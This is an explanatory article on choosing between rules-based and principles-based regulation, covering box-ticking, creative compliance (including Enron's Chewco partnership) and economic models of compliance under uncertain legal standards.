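# Principles-based and rules-based regulation, and the drift toward defensive compliance

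## What is the difference between a rule and a principle?

Regulators can write requirements for firms as rules or as principles. A rule specifies in advance what a firm must or must not do, so anyone can check compliance with little judgement. A principle, which lawyers often call a standard, states a purpose or a quality of conduct, such as fairness or reasonable care, and leaves its application to judgement. Under principles-based regulation, principles are the main obligations and firms must work out how to meet them. Lawyers and economists have argued about the choice between rules and principles for decades, mostly over tax, accounting and securities trading. Governments now face it again with frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

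Critics say that detailed rules produce box-ticking, where staff carry out listed steps without asking whether the steps reduce the risk, and creative compliance, where a firm meets the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Critics of principles say that principles leave evasive firms too much room. Some add that principles push nervous firms into defensive compliance, doing whatever protects the firm or its staff from blame or penalty, whether or not it reduces the risk.

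### One duty, three drafts

The difference is easiest to see when the same duty is written in different ways. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, the legal scholar Black (2008) drafts three versions of a firm's duty to promptly handle customers' orders to buy or sell securities such as shares.

| Draft | What the firm must do | Precision | Complexity | Fit with the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
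| Bright-line rule | Carry out every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day | High | Low | Poor when a customer would gain from waiting; easy to dodge |
| Principle | Pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly | Low | Low on paper, often high in use | Close, if firm and regulator agree on what fairness requires |
| Detailed rule | Carry out customers' orders within one business day in listed circumstances, with definitions and exceptions | High | High | Close, if the drafters chose the right conditions; gaps remain |

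A bright-line rule has a single precise test, such as a deadline or a numerical limit. A clerk can apply the deadline for share orders without asking a lawyer, but speed is only a proxy for fair treatment. Suppose a customer wants to sell 9,000 shares in a small company whose shares rarely trade. Selling them all today would push the price down, and selling them over a week would bring in more money, but the rule forbids the wait. The rule is over-inclusive because it forbids conduct that doesn't harm its purpose. It is also under-inclusive, meaning that it allows some conduct that defeats its purpose. A firm that sits on an order for 10,000 shares for a week out of laziness doesn't break the rule, because the deadline covers only smaller orders. Black points out that a firm could also bundle small orders together to escape the deadline. The size of an order may also be a bad guide to which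 customers need protection.

The principle covers both the lazy firm and the bundling firm. It also permits the week-long sale, but the firm now has to decide for itself whether waiting is fair, so it takes on interpretive risk, the risk that the regulator or a court will reject its reading. A worried firm might sell everything at once and file a note explaining why, which protects the firm but costs the customer money. The principle has only one written condition, but deciding whether a firm has met it may require as many facts as applying the detailed rule.

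The detailed rule is an attempt to list the exceptions. It can fit the purpose much better than the bare deadline while giving the firm more guidance than the word "fairly". But the firm must read more and gather more facts, and a list of circumstances always has boundaries that someone can exploit.

Colin Diver, then a law professor at Boston University, had done a similar exercise in 1983. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* compares three drafts of a rule on when airline pilots must retire. The rule is meant to stop pilots from flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. One draft bars anyone over sixty, as the American aviation regulator had done since 1959. Another bars anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. The third uses tables that combine experience, weight, blood pressure, eyesight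 and other factors.

Diver divides precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a settled meaning among the people who must read them, accessible if they can apply it to a real case without much effort, and congruent if its results match its purpose. The age limit is transparent but not very congruent, since it grounds safe pilots of sixty-one and may let some unsafe younger ones fly. Exempting fit older pilots would require a definition of "fit", which raises the same problem. "Reasonably healthy" is vague. A test of lifting 150 pounds and running five miles in forty minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. The medical tables may sort pilots accurately but are hard to use. On this account, drafters cannot avoid error and can only choose which kind to accept.

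### Why more precision does not always bring more certainty

Black argues that adding detail to a rule does not always make it more certain, so the differences in the table above are not simply a trade between certainty and fit. Each added condition brings another definition to argue about, another gap between definitions, and another chance that two provisions will conflict. In her view, certainty comes from the firm, the regulator and the tribunal with the final say understanding the words in the same way. Fairly precise wording helps them do this, but very intricate wording makes it harder.

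In Diver's pilot example, the vague draft would be exactly as transparent as the age limit if everyone in aviation took "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than sixty". In *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law*, the law professor Cunningham (2007) cites a real example, the Sherman Act, which is America's main antitrust statute. The Act relies on terms as loose as "restraint of trade", but a shared understanding of those terms has made it somewhat like a rule.

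Cunningham adds, drawing on earlier legal theory, that rules may give more certainty where an activity is simple, stable and low in stakes, and less where it is complex, changing and high in stakes. This is an argument about how language works, not a measurement. Diver sketched a possible measurement, which would give a sample of readers a set of hypothetical cases and record how often they agree with one another (transparency), how often they agree with the drafter (congruence) and how long they take (accessibility). He thought the results would still be only expensive proxies. If Cunningham's argument is right, neither rules nor principles will give much certainty at the start of a new industry, because firms and regulators have had no time to build a shared understanding.

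Two devices can help build one. Guidance is non-binding text in which a regulator or industry body explains how a firm can meet a requirement. A safe harbour is a stated course of conduct that the law treats as compliance. A regulator could, for instance, keep the duty to treat customers fairly and add that a firm which carries out an order within a day has met it. The firm with the 9,000 shares could then take the safe course or defend a different one. Both devices concern what Black calls the status of a requirement, meaning its legal force, which does not depend on how precisely it is worded.

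### Requirements about results and about management

Regulators have to decide what a duty is about as well as how precisely to word it. The order-handling drafts with a deadline concern an action. Under outcomes-based regulation, supervisors judge firms by the results they produce, so they would look at the prices customers got. The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, used this label for its own approach after 2009. Management-based regulation requires firms to plan and run their own risk controls, which supervisors inspect. A firm would write its own procedure for handling orders, and the supervisor would examine the procedure and check whether staff follow it.

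In industrial safety, the usual term for principles-based regulation is a goal-setting regime. The regulator sets the goal, and the operator chooses the means and justifies them. The operator often does this with a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

All of these overlap with principles-based regulation but differ from it, although people often use them as other names for it. An outcome can be a number, for example, and a numerical target is as open to gaming as any other bright-line rule. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, cites research on British public services, including hospitals, in which managers could "hit the target and miss the point". Outcomes stated in qualitative terms, such as acting with integrity, are harder to game but also harder to apply.

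Management-based regulation can likewise coexist with many detailed rules. Every regulator depends to some degree on firms' internal management, since inspectors cannot be everywhere. For Black, regulation is management-based when the regulator deliberately relies on firms' internal systems and focuses its attention on them.

A broadly worded duty also does not necessarily give discretion to the people who carry it out. Cunningham notes that a government may issue only vague provisions while people further down the hierarchy receive very exact ones. For example, a firm that has to treat customers fairly will probably give its clerks a deadline. The detailed rules are then in the firm's manual instead of the regulator's rulebook, so the firm can change them more quickly and outsiders may find them harder to see.

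### What the rulebook contains and what the regulator does

The wording of a duty does not settle how a regulator will apply it. Black therefore separates formal from substantive principles-based regulation. In the formal kind, general, purposive requirements dominate the rulebook, and any detailed rules flow from them. The substantive kind concerns practice. The regulator and firms repeatedly discuss what a requirement is for, and they settle disputes by its purpose more than by its wording. Supervisors look at outcomes and internal controls, firms have more responsibility for working out what to do, and enforcement takes account of how a firm has behaved. Black calls the combination of the two full principles-based regulation, and describes it as polycentric when trade associations, consultants and others also help to work out what the principles mean.

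Either kind can exist without the other. The Canadian province of British Columbia passed a plain-language, principles-based securities law in 2004 but had still not brought it into force when Black wrote. Its securities commission instead changed how it monitored and enforced the old requirements, so regulation became principles-based in practice while the written rules stayed detailed. After the energy company Enron collapsed, British regulators escaped much of the blame that fell on their American counterparts, partly by describing their approach to accounting as based on principles. Yet the legal scholar David Kershaw found the relevant British and American provisions almost identical. If that is right, any real difference between the two regimes lay in how people applied the provisions.

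Black warns that a rulebook full of principles may also work as a checklist in practice if regulators or courts interpret the principles rigidly, or if punishment is severe and hard to predict. Firms facing a penalty for every wrong guess will ask for exact instructions, and the regime will turn into a system of detailed rules even if its founders intended otherwise. A regulator can lower interpretive risk by publishing guidance, which makes misreadings less likely, or by penalizing misreadings less when firms took reasonable care.

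### What each form costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the best-known economic treatment of the choice, argues that rules typically cost more to create because someone has to work out their content beforehand. Principles cost more to use because each firm has to interpret them when deciding how to act, and a tribunal has to interpret them again when judging what the firm did. A regulator pays to write a requirement once, but the costs of using it recur, so frequent and similar cases favour a rule, while rare or varied ones favour a principle.

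Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what the law requires when they can find out cheaply what that is. A rule therefore has an advantage in shaping conduct, apart from any saving in legal fees.

Kaplow uses "rule" and "standard" more narrowly than is common. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) stresses that how detailed a law is and when it receives its content are separate matters, and that only the timing distinguishes a rule from a standard in his sense. For example, a legislature can set a crude rule in advance, and a court can develop a very intricate standard after the event.

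Invented figures can illustrate the cost argument. Suppose a rule costs £10 million to write and £10,000 to apply in each case, while a principle costs £1 million to write and £200,000 per case. The rule costs £9 million more to write but saves £190,000 per case, so the total costs are equal after 9,000,000 ÷ 190,000, or about 47 cases. The principle is cheaper after 10 cases, at £3 million against £10.1 million, but the rule is cheaper after 500, at £15 million against £101 million.

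This calculation assumes that the hazard doesn't change. If the regulator has to rewrite the rule once, at the full £10 million, the break-even point moves from 47 cases to 100. With ten cases a year and a rewrite every four years, each version covers only forty cases and the rule never becomes the cheaper choice. The cost of each case under a principle may also fall, because a tribunal's early decisions may settle later disputes. Cunningham describes something like this in American corporate law, where repeated application has given the broad duties of company directors a rule-like structure.

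A more serious omission is harm, since the figures count only the cost of writing and applying the law. They leave out the money a customer lost because the deadline forced a quick sale, and the damage that occurs before any tribunal has ruled on what a principle requires. That damage may be tolerable in a trade with thousands of small disputes, because each ruling informs the next case. Where the first case could be a disaster, a ruling afterwards comes too late for the victims, and the saving on drafting costs is tiny compared with the loss. This does not automatically favour a rule, because a rule aimed at the wrong thing would not have prevented the disaster either.

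Diver's scheme is broader and includes some of these omitted factors. Besides the costs of making and applying a rule, it includes the rate of compliance and the losses from over- and under-inclusiveness, including those that build up while a regulator is amending a bad rule. Under this scheme, more transparent wording may simply replace errors of misapplication with errors of misspecification, where officials read the requirement correctly but the requirement itself is wrong.

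Diver uses these costs to predict how precise different kinds of rules will be. He expects agencies with heavy caseloads to prefer bright-line rules, and of four American agencies he had studied, the mine safety agency had both the largest caseload and the most transparent standard for setting penalties. He expects legislatures and multi-member commissions to prefer vague wording, because members who disagree about substance can still agree on the word "reasonable". He also expects standards for granting licences to be more open than prohibitions, since a licensing decision is usually a prediction about something large and complicated. Exceptions include driving licences, where officials decide huge numbers of small cases. Diver distrusts generalisation here, however, and concludes that the right degree of precision varies from rule to rule.

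### Whether a whole system can be principles-based

Cunningham accepts that individual provisions can be sorted on a scale from exact to vague, although their names are an unreliable guide. The American "business judgment rule" is a broad principle, and "generally accepted accounting principles" include many rules. Cunningham objects to classifying whole systems in the same way. Counting the provisions of each type would not be enough, because a system's character also depends on how officials apply the provisions and how the provisions interact.

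Rules can also inform how people apply principles. Many traffic codes set speed limits and also require drivers to keep to a reasonable speed, which drivers judge partly from the limits posted on similar roads. American insider trading law also combines a rule with a principle. One provision makes designated company insiders hand over any profit from buying and selling the company's securities within six months, whatever their intent. Another broadly bans fraud, and courts have extended it to trading on inside information by many other people. The law could be called rules-based if it had only the first provision, or principles-based if it had only the second, but Cunningham sees no sensible label for a system that has both.

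How officials apply the law makes the labels even less clear. Cunningham quotes the legal theorist Frederick Schauer, who distinguishes legal cultures that read rules literally from those that bend them to reach the right result, and places the United States in the second group. Yet much of the world describes American securities law and accounting as rules-based. Cunningham attributes the labels mostly to politics, since jurisdictions compete for business and authority and can promote themselves by calling their systems "principles-based."

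Black concedes much of this. She agrees that putting principles in a rulebook does not determine how a regulator will implement or enforce them, which is why she separates formal principles-based regulation from the substantive kind. In the later paper she presents her categories as ideal types in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, deliberately simplified models for comparison with real regimes, which need not match any of them exactly.

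The reply seems sound, but it keeps the terms only for describing parts of a regime and gives up using them to label the whole, which concedes most of what Cunningham wanted. The Financial Services Authority's Handbook, for example, set eleven general principles above several thousand pages of more detailed provisions. This was formal principles-based regulation by Black's definition, but we can't infer from that label how the Authority's supervisors behaved when they visited a bank.

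## How do detailed rules lead to box-ticking and evasion?

A firm acting in good faith can follow every step of a detailed rule and still not address its worst hazard, because the rule doesn't mention it. Firms that want to evade the rule can also study it to find what it doesn't cover. Research on box-ticking comes mostly from safety inspection, and research on evasion mostly from accounting.

### How a checklist draws attention away from other hazards

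Bardach and Kagan (1981) interviewed executives, officials and inspectors for *Going by the Book*, which begins with a dispute about lunchrooms. An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, visited an aluminium smelter and applied a rule that public gathering places need a second exit. The smelter's lunchrooms had no rear exits. Workers could have been trapped only if molten metal had spilled, run into a side corridor and started a fire, and the lunchroom walls were cinder block. The company's safety director said that nothing like this had happened in the plant's fifteen years. Adding doors to ten lunchrooms would cost $60,000, which he wanted to spend on reducing larger risks.

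The company's plants received 30 to 50 inspections and about 225 citations a year, yet it had paid only $25,000 in fines over seven years. That is about $16 per citation, so the fines hardly mattered. The main burden was the repair money and the managers' time. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) describe a model of the firm in which managers cannot attend to everything and concentrate on whatever seems most important at the time. An inspection changes what seems important. This is useful if the inspector finds a serious hazard that managers had missed, but if the inspector finds that a door is missing, managers replace the door first and other repairs wait.

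Inspectors have their own reasons to keep to the listed rules. A missing exit is easy to prove, but an inspector who cites a hazard that no rule mentions may have to argue the case and lose. According to a 1979 critique of OSHA on the Cato Institute's website, inspectors had strong motives to cite long lists of violations as evidence of good work. Bardach and Kagan blame overregulation on inspectors' caution rather than their zeal, since an official who follows agency regulations stays out of trouble.

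The list also tends to grow. After an accident that no rule covered, the obvious response is to add one. Removing a rule is harder, presumably because whoever removes it will be blamed if something goes wrong later. Bardach and Kagan call this a "ratchet effect". The Mercatus Center, an American research centre critical of regulation, describes the same pattern in federal law, where each scandal or accident adds new rules to the old ones. By its count, the federal code had passed 170,000 pages in 2012. Page counts don't measure whether the rules are worth having. But unless the regulator hires more inspectors, each new item leaves less time to check the others and to look for problems that aren't on the list.

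The lunchroom story is one manager's account, and Bardach and Kagan did not investigate its details. They also wrote a reply that an OSHA official might have given, which they based on interviews with regulators. The agency was responsible for almost five million workplaces, so it had to simplify. A firm that protected workers as well as the rule did could apply for a variance, meaning permission to depart from the rule. Field inspectors could not waive rules, because firms might then bribe, manipulate or intimidate them, and because not all 3,000 inspectors had the training or character for it.

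This is a serious defence of rules, because an inspector who can excuse one smelter from installing ten unnecessary doors can also excuse a plant where workers would be trapped without them. But rules do not remove this power entirely, since an inspector who may not waive a rule can still overlook a violation. Jung and Makowsky (2013), in *The Determinants of Federal and State Enforcement of Workplace Safety Regulations*, analysed 1.6 million OSHA inspections from 1990 to 2010. State agencies found fewer violations as unemployment rose, and larger companies received more lenient treatment.

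### Nursing homes in Australia and the United States

If detailed rules limit discretion, two inspectors who visit the same place should reach similar results. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, tested this idea on nursing homes. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards, including requirements that homes respect residents' dignity and provide a "homelike environment". The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and with state rules included, most American inspectors were checking over a thousand requirements. The Braithwaites liked the aims of the Australian standards but expected inspectors to apply them inconsistently.

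To find out, they placed one experienced nurse in each of about fifty Australian homes at the same time as the official team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team could not discuss the standards during the visit, and each then rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" without seeing the other's ratings. The reliability coefficient for total scores was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match, and rose to 0.96 after the two sides compared notes. Even on "homelike environment", the nurse and the team gave the same rating in 88% of homes before conferring.

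On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half of the homes passed, and the raters agreed about failures as often as about passes. High agreement would mean little if nearly every home had passed, because two raters who each pass 90% of homes at random will both pass a given home 81% of the time.

The American figures come from three earlier studies in which a second team checked the first team's work.

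| American study | Homes | Time between inspections | Overlap in the faults cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, state and federal teams | 20 | About 30 days | Both teams cited 8% of all faults |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of all faults |
| Tennessee, two state teams | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the first team's faults |

Repairs between visits can't easily explain the low figures. If homes had fixed their faults, the second team should have found fewer, but in Tennessee it found twice as many.

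The two countries' percentages measure different things, however, and the difference makes Australia look better. The Australian figures count it as agreement when both raters pass a home on a standard, while the American figures count only faults. Two American teams could agree on 480 of 500 standards and still have no citation in common. The Australian results can be roughly converted to the American measure. Homes in the Australian study met 18 of the 31 standards on average, so they failed 13. If the raters agreed on 88% of standards overall, they would have differed on three or four per home, and about three quarters of the failures would have been on both lists. That is still well above the best American result, but the gap is much smaller than a comparison of 0.93 with 8% suggests.

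The Braithwaites also watched 103 inspections in the two countries, which help explain the numbers. An Australian team spent an average of 6.5 hours in a home, or about half an hour of one person's time per standard. The same effort spread over a thousand requirements would allow one minute for each. American teams were larger and stayed longer, but not by enough to make up the difference. They forgot some standards entirely, and one inspector said that his state used 10% of its rules repeatedly and most of them never. One team marked every dietary standard as met because the kitchen's problems looked too serious to examine in the time allowed. Two weeks later, a dietician failed the home on many of those standards.

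American inspectors typically noticed a problem first and then searched the long list of rules for one to cite. They could record the problem under one rule, several, or a minor one with no real consequences, depending on how serious it seemed or how hard the home had been trying. Legislators had written the long list to limit inspectors' discretion, but it gave them more.

Nursing home managers learned what inspectors counted. Where inspectors ticked off each resident who attended an activity, staff wheeled in sleeping residents to raise the numbers. Homes also built files to match the inspection forms, and one manager called the result "paper compliance without real compliance". In New York, a protocol required inspectors to judge from the patient's chart whether a bedsore was healing. One inspector watched the treatment and found poor care and a worsening sore. The officials evaluating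 the protocol classed the inspector's decision to watch the treatment as a departure from instructions.

The American list grew mainly because people pressed for narrower standards, not because of accidents. When two inspectors rated similar homes differently, the homes complained that the standard was too vague. Consumer groups wanted narrower standards because they thought broad ones were unenforceable, and legislators who suspected inspectors of being too soft wanted them too. Each time, officials split one standard into two or three. The new standards still contained vague words, so the complaints continued.

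Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that their hypothesis may be untrue, since every study was small and had flaws. A longer list also gives inspectors more ways to file the same fault under different numbers, which lowers measured agreement even when both teams have seen the same problem. Ratings can also be consistent but wrong. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, while the Australian visits reliably missed such problems.

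The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the standards' wording. Australian homes were smaller, 93% of their directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards, and inspectors had to explain their ratings to managers face to face. These conditions helped build the shared understanding that Black considers the real source of certainty. The study is strong evidence against the claim that broad standards must produce arbitrary inspection, but it gives much less support for shortening the rulebook without paying for the training and discussion.

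### How firms comply with a rule and defeat it

The managers who wheeled sleeping residents into the activity room were practising a simple form of creative compliance. *The Elusive Spirit of the Law*, a 1991 article by the sociologist Doreen McBarnet and the lawyer Christopher Whelan, described a more sophisticated form. Its main example was off-balance-sheet finance, which is borrowing arranged so that the debt stays out of a company's published accounts. This helps companies because lenders often make them promise to keep their debt below some multiple of their equity, the money that owners have put in, and hidden debt does not count towards the limit.

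McBarnet and Whelan trace the problem to formalism, by which they mean a preference for precise definitions, literal reading and the legal form of a deal over its economic substance. If debt is defined precisely, a company's advisers know exactly which features make an arrangement count as debt. They can then design an arrangement that has the same economic effect but lacks one of those features. Because the company has broken no rule, it can defend the arrangement openly without fear of a penalty. If the regulator tightens the definition, the advisers design around the new one.

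Leasing is a simple example. For decades, American accounting rules required a company to treat a lease as a purchase and show the debt on its balance sheet if the lease ran for at least 75% of the asset's useful life. A company leasing a machine that would last twenty years could keep the debt off its balance sheet by signing for fourteen years instead of fifteen, as long as the lease also passed a few other tests, although the company's position was nearly the same either way.

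*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments testing whether precision encourages this behaviour. Chief financial officers decided how to report leases under either a more precise or a less precise standard. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively, by keeping the lease off the balance sheet, and they agreed with one another more often. As in the nursing-home result, broader wording went with more agreement.

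The experiments also tested the effect of the audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's accounts. Under the precise standard, finance chiefs reported less aggressively when the committee was strong than when it was weak. Under the less precise standard, the committee's strength had no detectable effect. So the harm from precise wording seems to depend partly on whether anyone inside the firm can refuse aggressive reporting.

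The result has clear limits. According to Brattle's *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017), a review by an economic consultancy, the study tested nearly 100 American executives on hypothetical leases. The executives were judging deals that someone else had written, whereas real creative compliance often consists of rewriting the deal. Brattle suggests that fear of litigation may explain the restraint. If so, principles might restrain executives less in a country where investors rarely sue.

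In Schantl and Wagenhofer's model (*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, 2021), principles-based standards give investors more relevant information but are harder to enforce, so the better choice depends partly on the penalties for misreporting.

### Enron and the 3% test

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 and became the standard example of what precise accounting rules allow. It did much of its damage through special-purpose entities, which are separate companies or partnerships created for a particular transaction. A company could leave such an entity's debts out of its own accounts if an independent owner invested equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets, kept that money at risk, and controlled the entity. The equity requirement is a bright-line rule, while the control requirement is much closer to a principle.

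*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), by three members of Enron's board, reconstructs how the company used these entities. In 1997, a Californian public pension fund was leaving a joint venture with Enron. Without a new partner, Enron would have had to report the venture's debts as its own, so its staff helped to create one of these entities, Chewco, to buy the fund's share. An Enron employee, Michael Kopper, managed Chewco.

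Chewco had about $383.5 million in capital. Barclays Bank lent $240 million, which Enron guaranteed, and the joint venture advanced $132 million. The remaining $11.5 million, almost exactly 3% of the total, was supposed to be the outside equity. But Enron had found no outside investors. Kopper put in about $125,000, and Barclays lent the other $11.4 million through two intermediate companies. The documents described these loans as "certificates" and the interest as "yield", so that the bank could call the money a loan while Enron called it equity. Powers and colleagues note that this was not unusual at the time.

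Up to this point it is a textbook case of creative compliance. But Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security for its loans. Money secured by cash is not at risk, so at most $4.9 million of the equity could count, or about 1.3% of Chewco's capital. Chewco therefore failed the 3% test, and Enron should have included both Chewco and the joint venture in its accounts from the start. When Enron corrected its accounts for Chewco and one other partnership in November 2001, its reported debt rose by between $561 million and $711 million for each year from 1997 to 2000.

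So Enron broke the most famous bright-line rule in the scandal. Other transactions look more like attempts to follow the form of the rules while evading their purpose. For example, Enron claimed that agreements with outside parties protected it against investment losses, but the other party was an entity in which only Enron had a substantial stake. Powers and colleagues think the accounting for such deals was probably wrong as well, despite "creative efforts to circumvent accounting principles".

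Chewco can be used to argue for either kind of requirement. The blog post *Enron's Special Purpose Entities* (2006) concludes that the scandal shows a need for detailed rules, and the investigation gives this view some support. The investigators could say definitely that Chewco failed the 3% test, but they could not give a firm answer on whether Kopper controlled Chewco, or whether Enron controlled it through him, because the assessment was subjective. An accountant who wanted to stop the deal would have found it much easier to point to the missing $6.6 million than to argue about control. This is one of the better reasons to have bright-line rules inside a firm, where the person objecting is often junior to the people who want the deal.

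The 3% test was a poor measure of who bore the risk. If outsiders had put up $11.5 million and controlled Chewco, Enron could have guaranteed a $240 million loan and still kept the debt off its balance sheet. The test was clear, but that did not help when nobody acted on it. Several of the Enron employees involved said they did not remember the cash security, though others told the investigators that people had discussed it openly. Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor, reviewed the transaction, and its chief executive later testified that the firm had not known about the security. Andersen billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and related partnerships, on top of its audit fees.

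Many people nevertheless blamed the form of the rules. Cunningham recounts that the chairman of the American securities regulator told the Senate in 2002 that American accounting rested on rules instead of broad principles, and that Congress ordered a study of a principles-based alternative. In Accountancy Age's *'UK standards would have prevented Enron'*, Enron vice-president Sherron Watkins said a colleague who had worked in London had told her the company could not have got away with the same practices there.

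This was second-hand opinion, but British regulators and accountants took much the same position. Kershaw compared the two countries' provisions, found them almost identical, and concluded in *Evading Enron* (2005) that the British claim was "without foundation". He also argued that the claim did harm by steering British reform away from some of the most important American lessons.

If Kershaw is right about the text, the form of the rules can't explain why the scandal happened in one country and not the other. It could still have made Enron's schemes easier in the United States, and the leasing experiments give some reason to think precise wording has this effect. But Enron is weak evidence for it, because the company broke the precise rule it is famous for gaming, its auditor earned large fees for advising on the deals, and Kopper personally profited from Chewco.

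### Which firms do precise rules suit?

Box-ticking and evasion depend on the kind of firm as well as the kind of rule. The legal scholar Robert Baldwin drew on British health and safety regulation to develop this point in his 1990 article *Why Rules Don't Work*. He distinguished firms by whether they intend to comply and how much they know, and argued that different firms call for different rules.

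The smelter was, by its safety director's account, a willing and well-informed firm. Precise rules did little for it and diverted some of its money. But a well-meaning workshop owner who has never heard of a particular solvent may welcome an exact instruction. If the owner doesn't care about the solvent, an exact rule helps the inspector, who can show a breach without arguing about what was reasonable. This is the strongest part of the case for rules, because a principle relies on the firm to work out what it requires, and an unwilling firm will not make that effort.

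The argument has an exception for firms that are unwilling to comply but well advised. Enron could pay people to study a threshold and design around it, so for such a firm a precise rule partly shows how to evade it. A regulator could treat the four kinds of firm differently if it could tell them apart, and Bardach and Kagan found that successful regulators understood how much firms vary and had some discretion to respond. But that discretion brings back the risks of bribery and favouritism that led OSHA to withhold it. Little research exists to settle how far a regulator should go. A paper published by the UK government on goal-based and rule-based regulation found few studies that compared the two systematically, and noted that pure versions of either are rare.

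## Why do open principles make some firms evade and others over-comply?

Black argues that a principles-based regime can let firms do too little and make firms too cautious at the same time, although the two complaints seem to contradict each other. For the first complaint, she cites the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which blamed the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among savings institutions in the 1980s, on a move to principles-based regulation.

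In a simple economic model, one principle can produce both responses even when firms are alike. Baldwin sorted firms by how willing they were to comply and how well informed they were, but in this model all firms are equally selfish and well informed. The penalty alone can determine whether a firm does too little or too much.

### How a firm chooses when it is unsure what the duty requires

Richard Craswell and John Calfee developed the model in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). A working paper from the same period, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), sets out the mathematics. It is easiest to follow when the penalty is a fixed sum. The firm then picks the level of care x that minimises

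c(x) + p(x)L

where c(x) is the cost of the care, p(x) is the chance that a regulator or court finds the firm in breach, and L is the penalty. The firm knows the odds, but it learns where the tribunal draws the line only after it has acted. It is also risk-neutral, which means that it treats a 10% chance of losing £10 million as equal to a certain loss of £1 million. Calfee and Craswell write their equations in terms of harmful activity instead of care, but the trade-off is the same.

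Suppose a firm can spend £4 million, £5 million, £6 million or £7 million on care, and the regulator wants it to spend £5 million. The firm's duty is only to "take reasonable care". These figures are invented.

| Spending on care | Chance of a breach finding | Expected total cost, £20m penalty | Expected total cost, £2m penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4m | 70% | £18m | **£5.4m** |
| £5m | 40% | £13m | £5.8m |
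| £6m | 15% | £9m | £6.3m |
| £7m | 5% | **£8m** | £7.1m |

The regulator wants the firm to spend £5 million on care, but the firm's cheapest choice is £7 million if the penalty is £20 million and £4 million if it is £2 million. The firm understands the duty in both cases, but it compares the cost of more care with the penalty it expects to avoid. Raising its spending from £5 million to £6 million lowers the chance of a breach finding by 25 percentage points, which is worth £5 million to the firm if the penalty is £20 million but only £0.5 million if the penalty is £2 million.

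Under a clear rule, where the tribunal always found a breach if the firm spent less than £5 million and never if it spent £5 million or more, the firm would spend exactly £5 million under either penalty. Under the vague duty, £5 million is the cheapest choice only if the penalty is between about £3.3 million and £4 million. A regulator could aim for that range only if it knew the odds in the table, and real regulators usually don't.

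### Why a narrow miss matters so much

In the full model the penalty depends on the harm. Calfee and Craswell write x for the level of harmful activity and F(x) for the chance that a court holds the firm liable. If H(x) stands for the harm and x* for the level of activity that is best for society, the firm's incentive at x* is

[1 − F(x*)]H′(x*) − F′(x*)H(x*)

where the marks ′ mean rates of change. If the result is positive, the firm does more of the harmful activity than it should, and if it is negative, the firm over-complies. The left-hand term is the extra harm from a little more activity, multiplied by the chance that the firm will never have to pay for it. This pushes the firm towards doing too little about the hazard. The right-hand term is the rise in the chance of liability, multiplied by the whole bill, and it pushes the firm towards caution. Calfee and Craswell say that traditional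 models of deterrence overlooked this second effect, apparently because they assumed that the chance of punishment depended on the amount of law enforcement and not on how bad the conduct was.

The second effect depends on what happens to a firm that narrowly misses the standard. Suppose sparks from a railway cause £10 million of fire damage to neighbouring fields each year, and a court decides that a careful railway would have caused £9 million. The railway owes £10 million if the court makes it pay for all the damage, but £1 million if it pays only for the excess. A railway that caused £9 million of damage would owe nothing in either case. So when courts charge for all the damage, a firm just short of the standard can avoid the whole bill by improving slightly, and firms that are unsure what the standard is have a reason to do much more than they think it requires. Calfee and Craswell show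 that when courts charge only for the excess, uncertainty leads only to under-compliance.

This undermines the traditional advice to divide the penalty by the chance of punishment. For example, if half of all offenders are punished, the advice is to double the penalty. That works if the court charges only for the excess harm, but if it charges for all the harm, the right multiplier is smaller, and it is below one wherever firms would otherwise over-comply.

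Calfee and Craswell show that a tribunal's mistakes need not cancel out, even if it is too strict as often as it is too lenient. In their example about accident risk, such errors usually produce over-compliance, unless the right level of care brings the risk almost to zero. In that case little expected harm remains, so firms have less to gain from taking further care. The example assumes that firms are risk-neutral. Firms that dislike risk have a stronger reason to be cautious, since they will pay extra to avoid a penalty.

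Tightening the standard usually makes firms more careful, though by less than the standard has moved. It can also make a firm that already falls well short less careful, because a little more care then barely improves its chance of passing.

Legal uncertainty can harm firms even if it hardly changes what they do. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain that when a standard becomes less certain, a firm can gain only a little by adjusting its care. But the regulator is more likely to disapprove of what the firm has done, and the firm gains nothing if it turns out to have exceeded the standard by a wide margin. They use this to explain why large, well-advised companies ask agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules as long as they are clear. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) specifies that uncertainty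 harms firms when worse conduct is more likely to bring enforcement, as in the table above.

### Who pays the penalty and who pays for the care

The model treats a firm as one decision-maker who pays for everything. This is often untrue, and it changes the predictions.

If a company has only £2 million in assets and its owners can walk away when it goes bankrupt, they will treat a £20 million penalty as if it were £2 million. A small, thinly funded firm may therefore evade a duty that makes a large bank over-comply.

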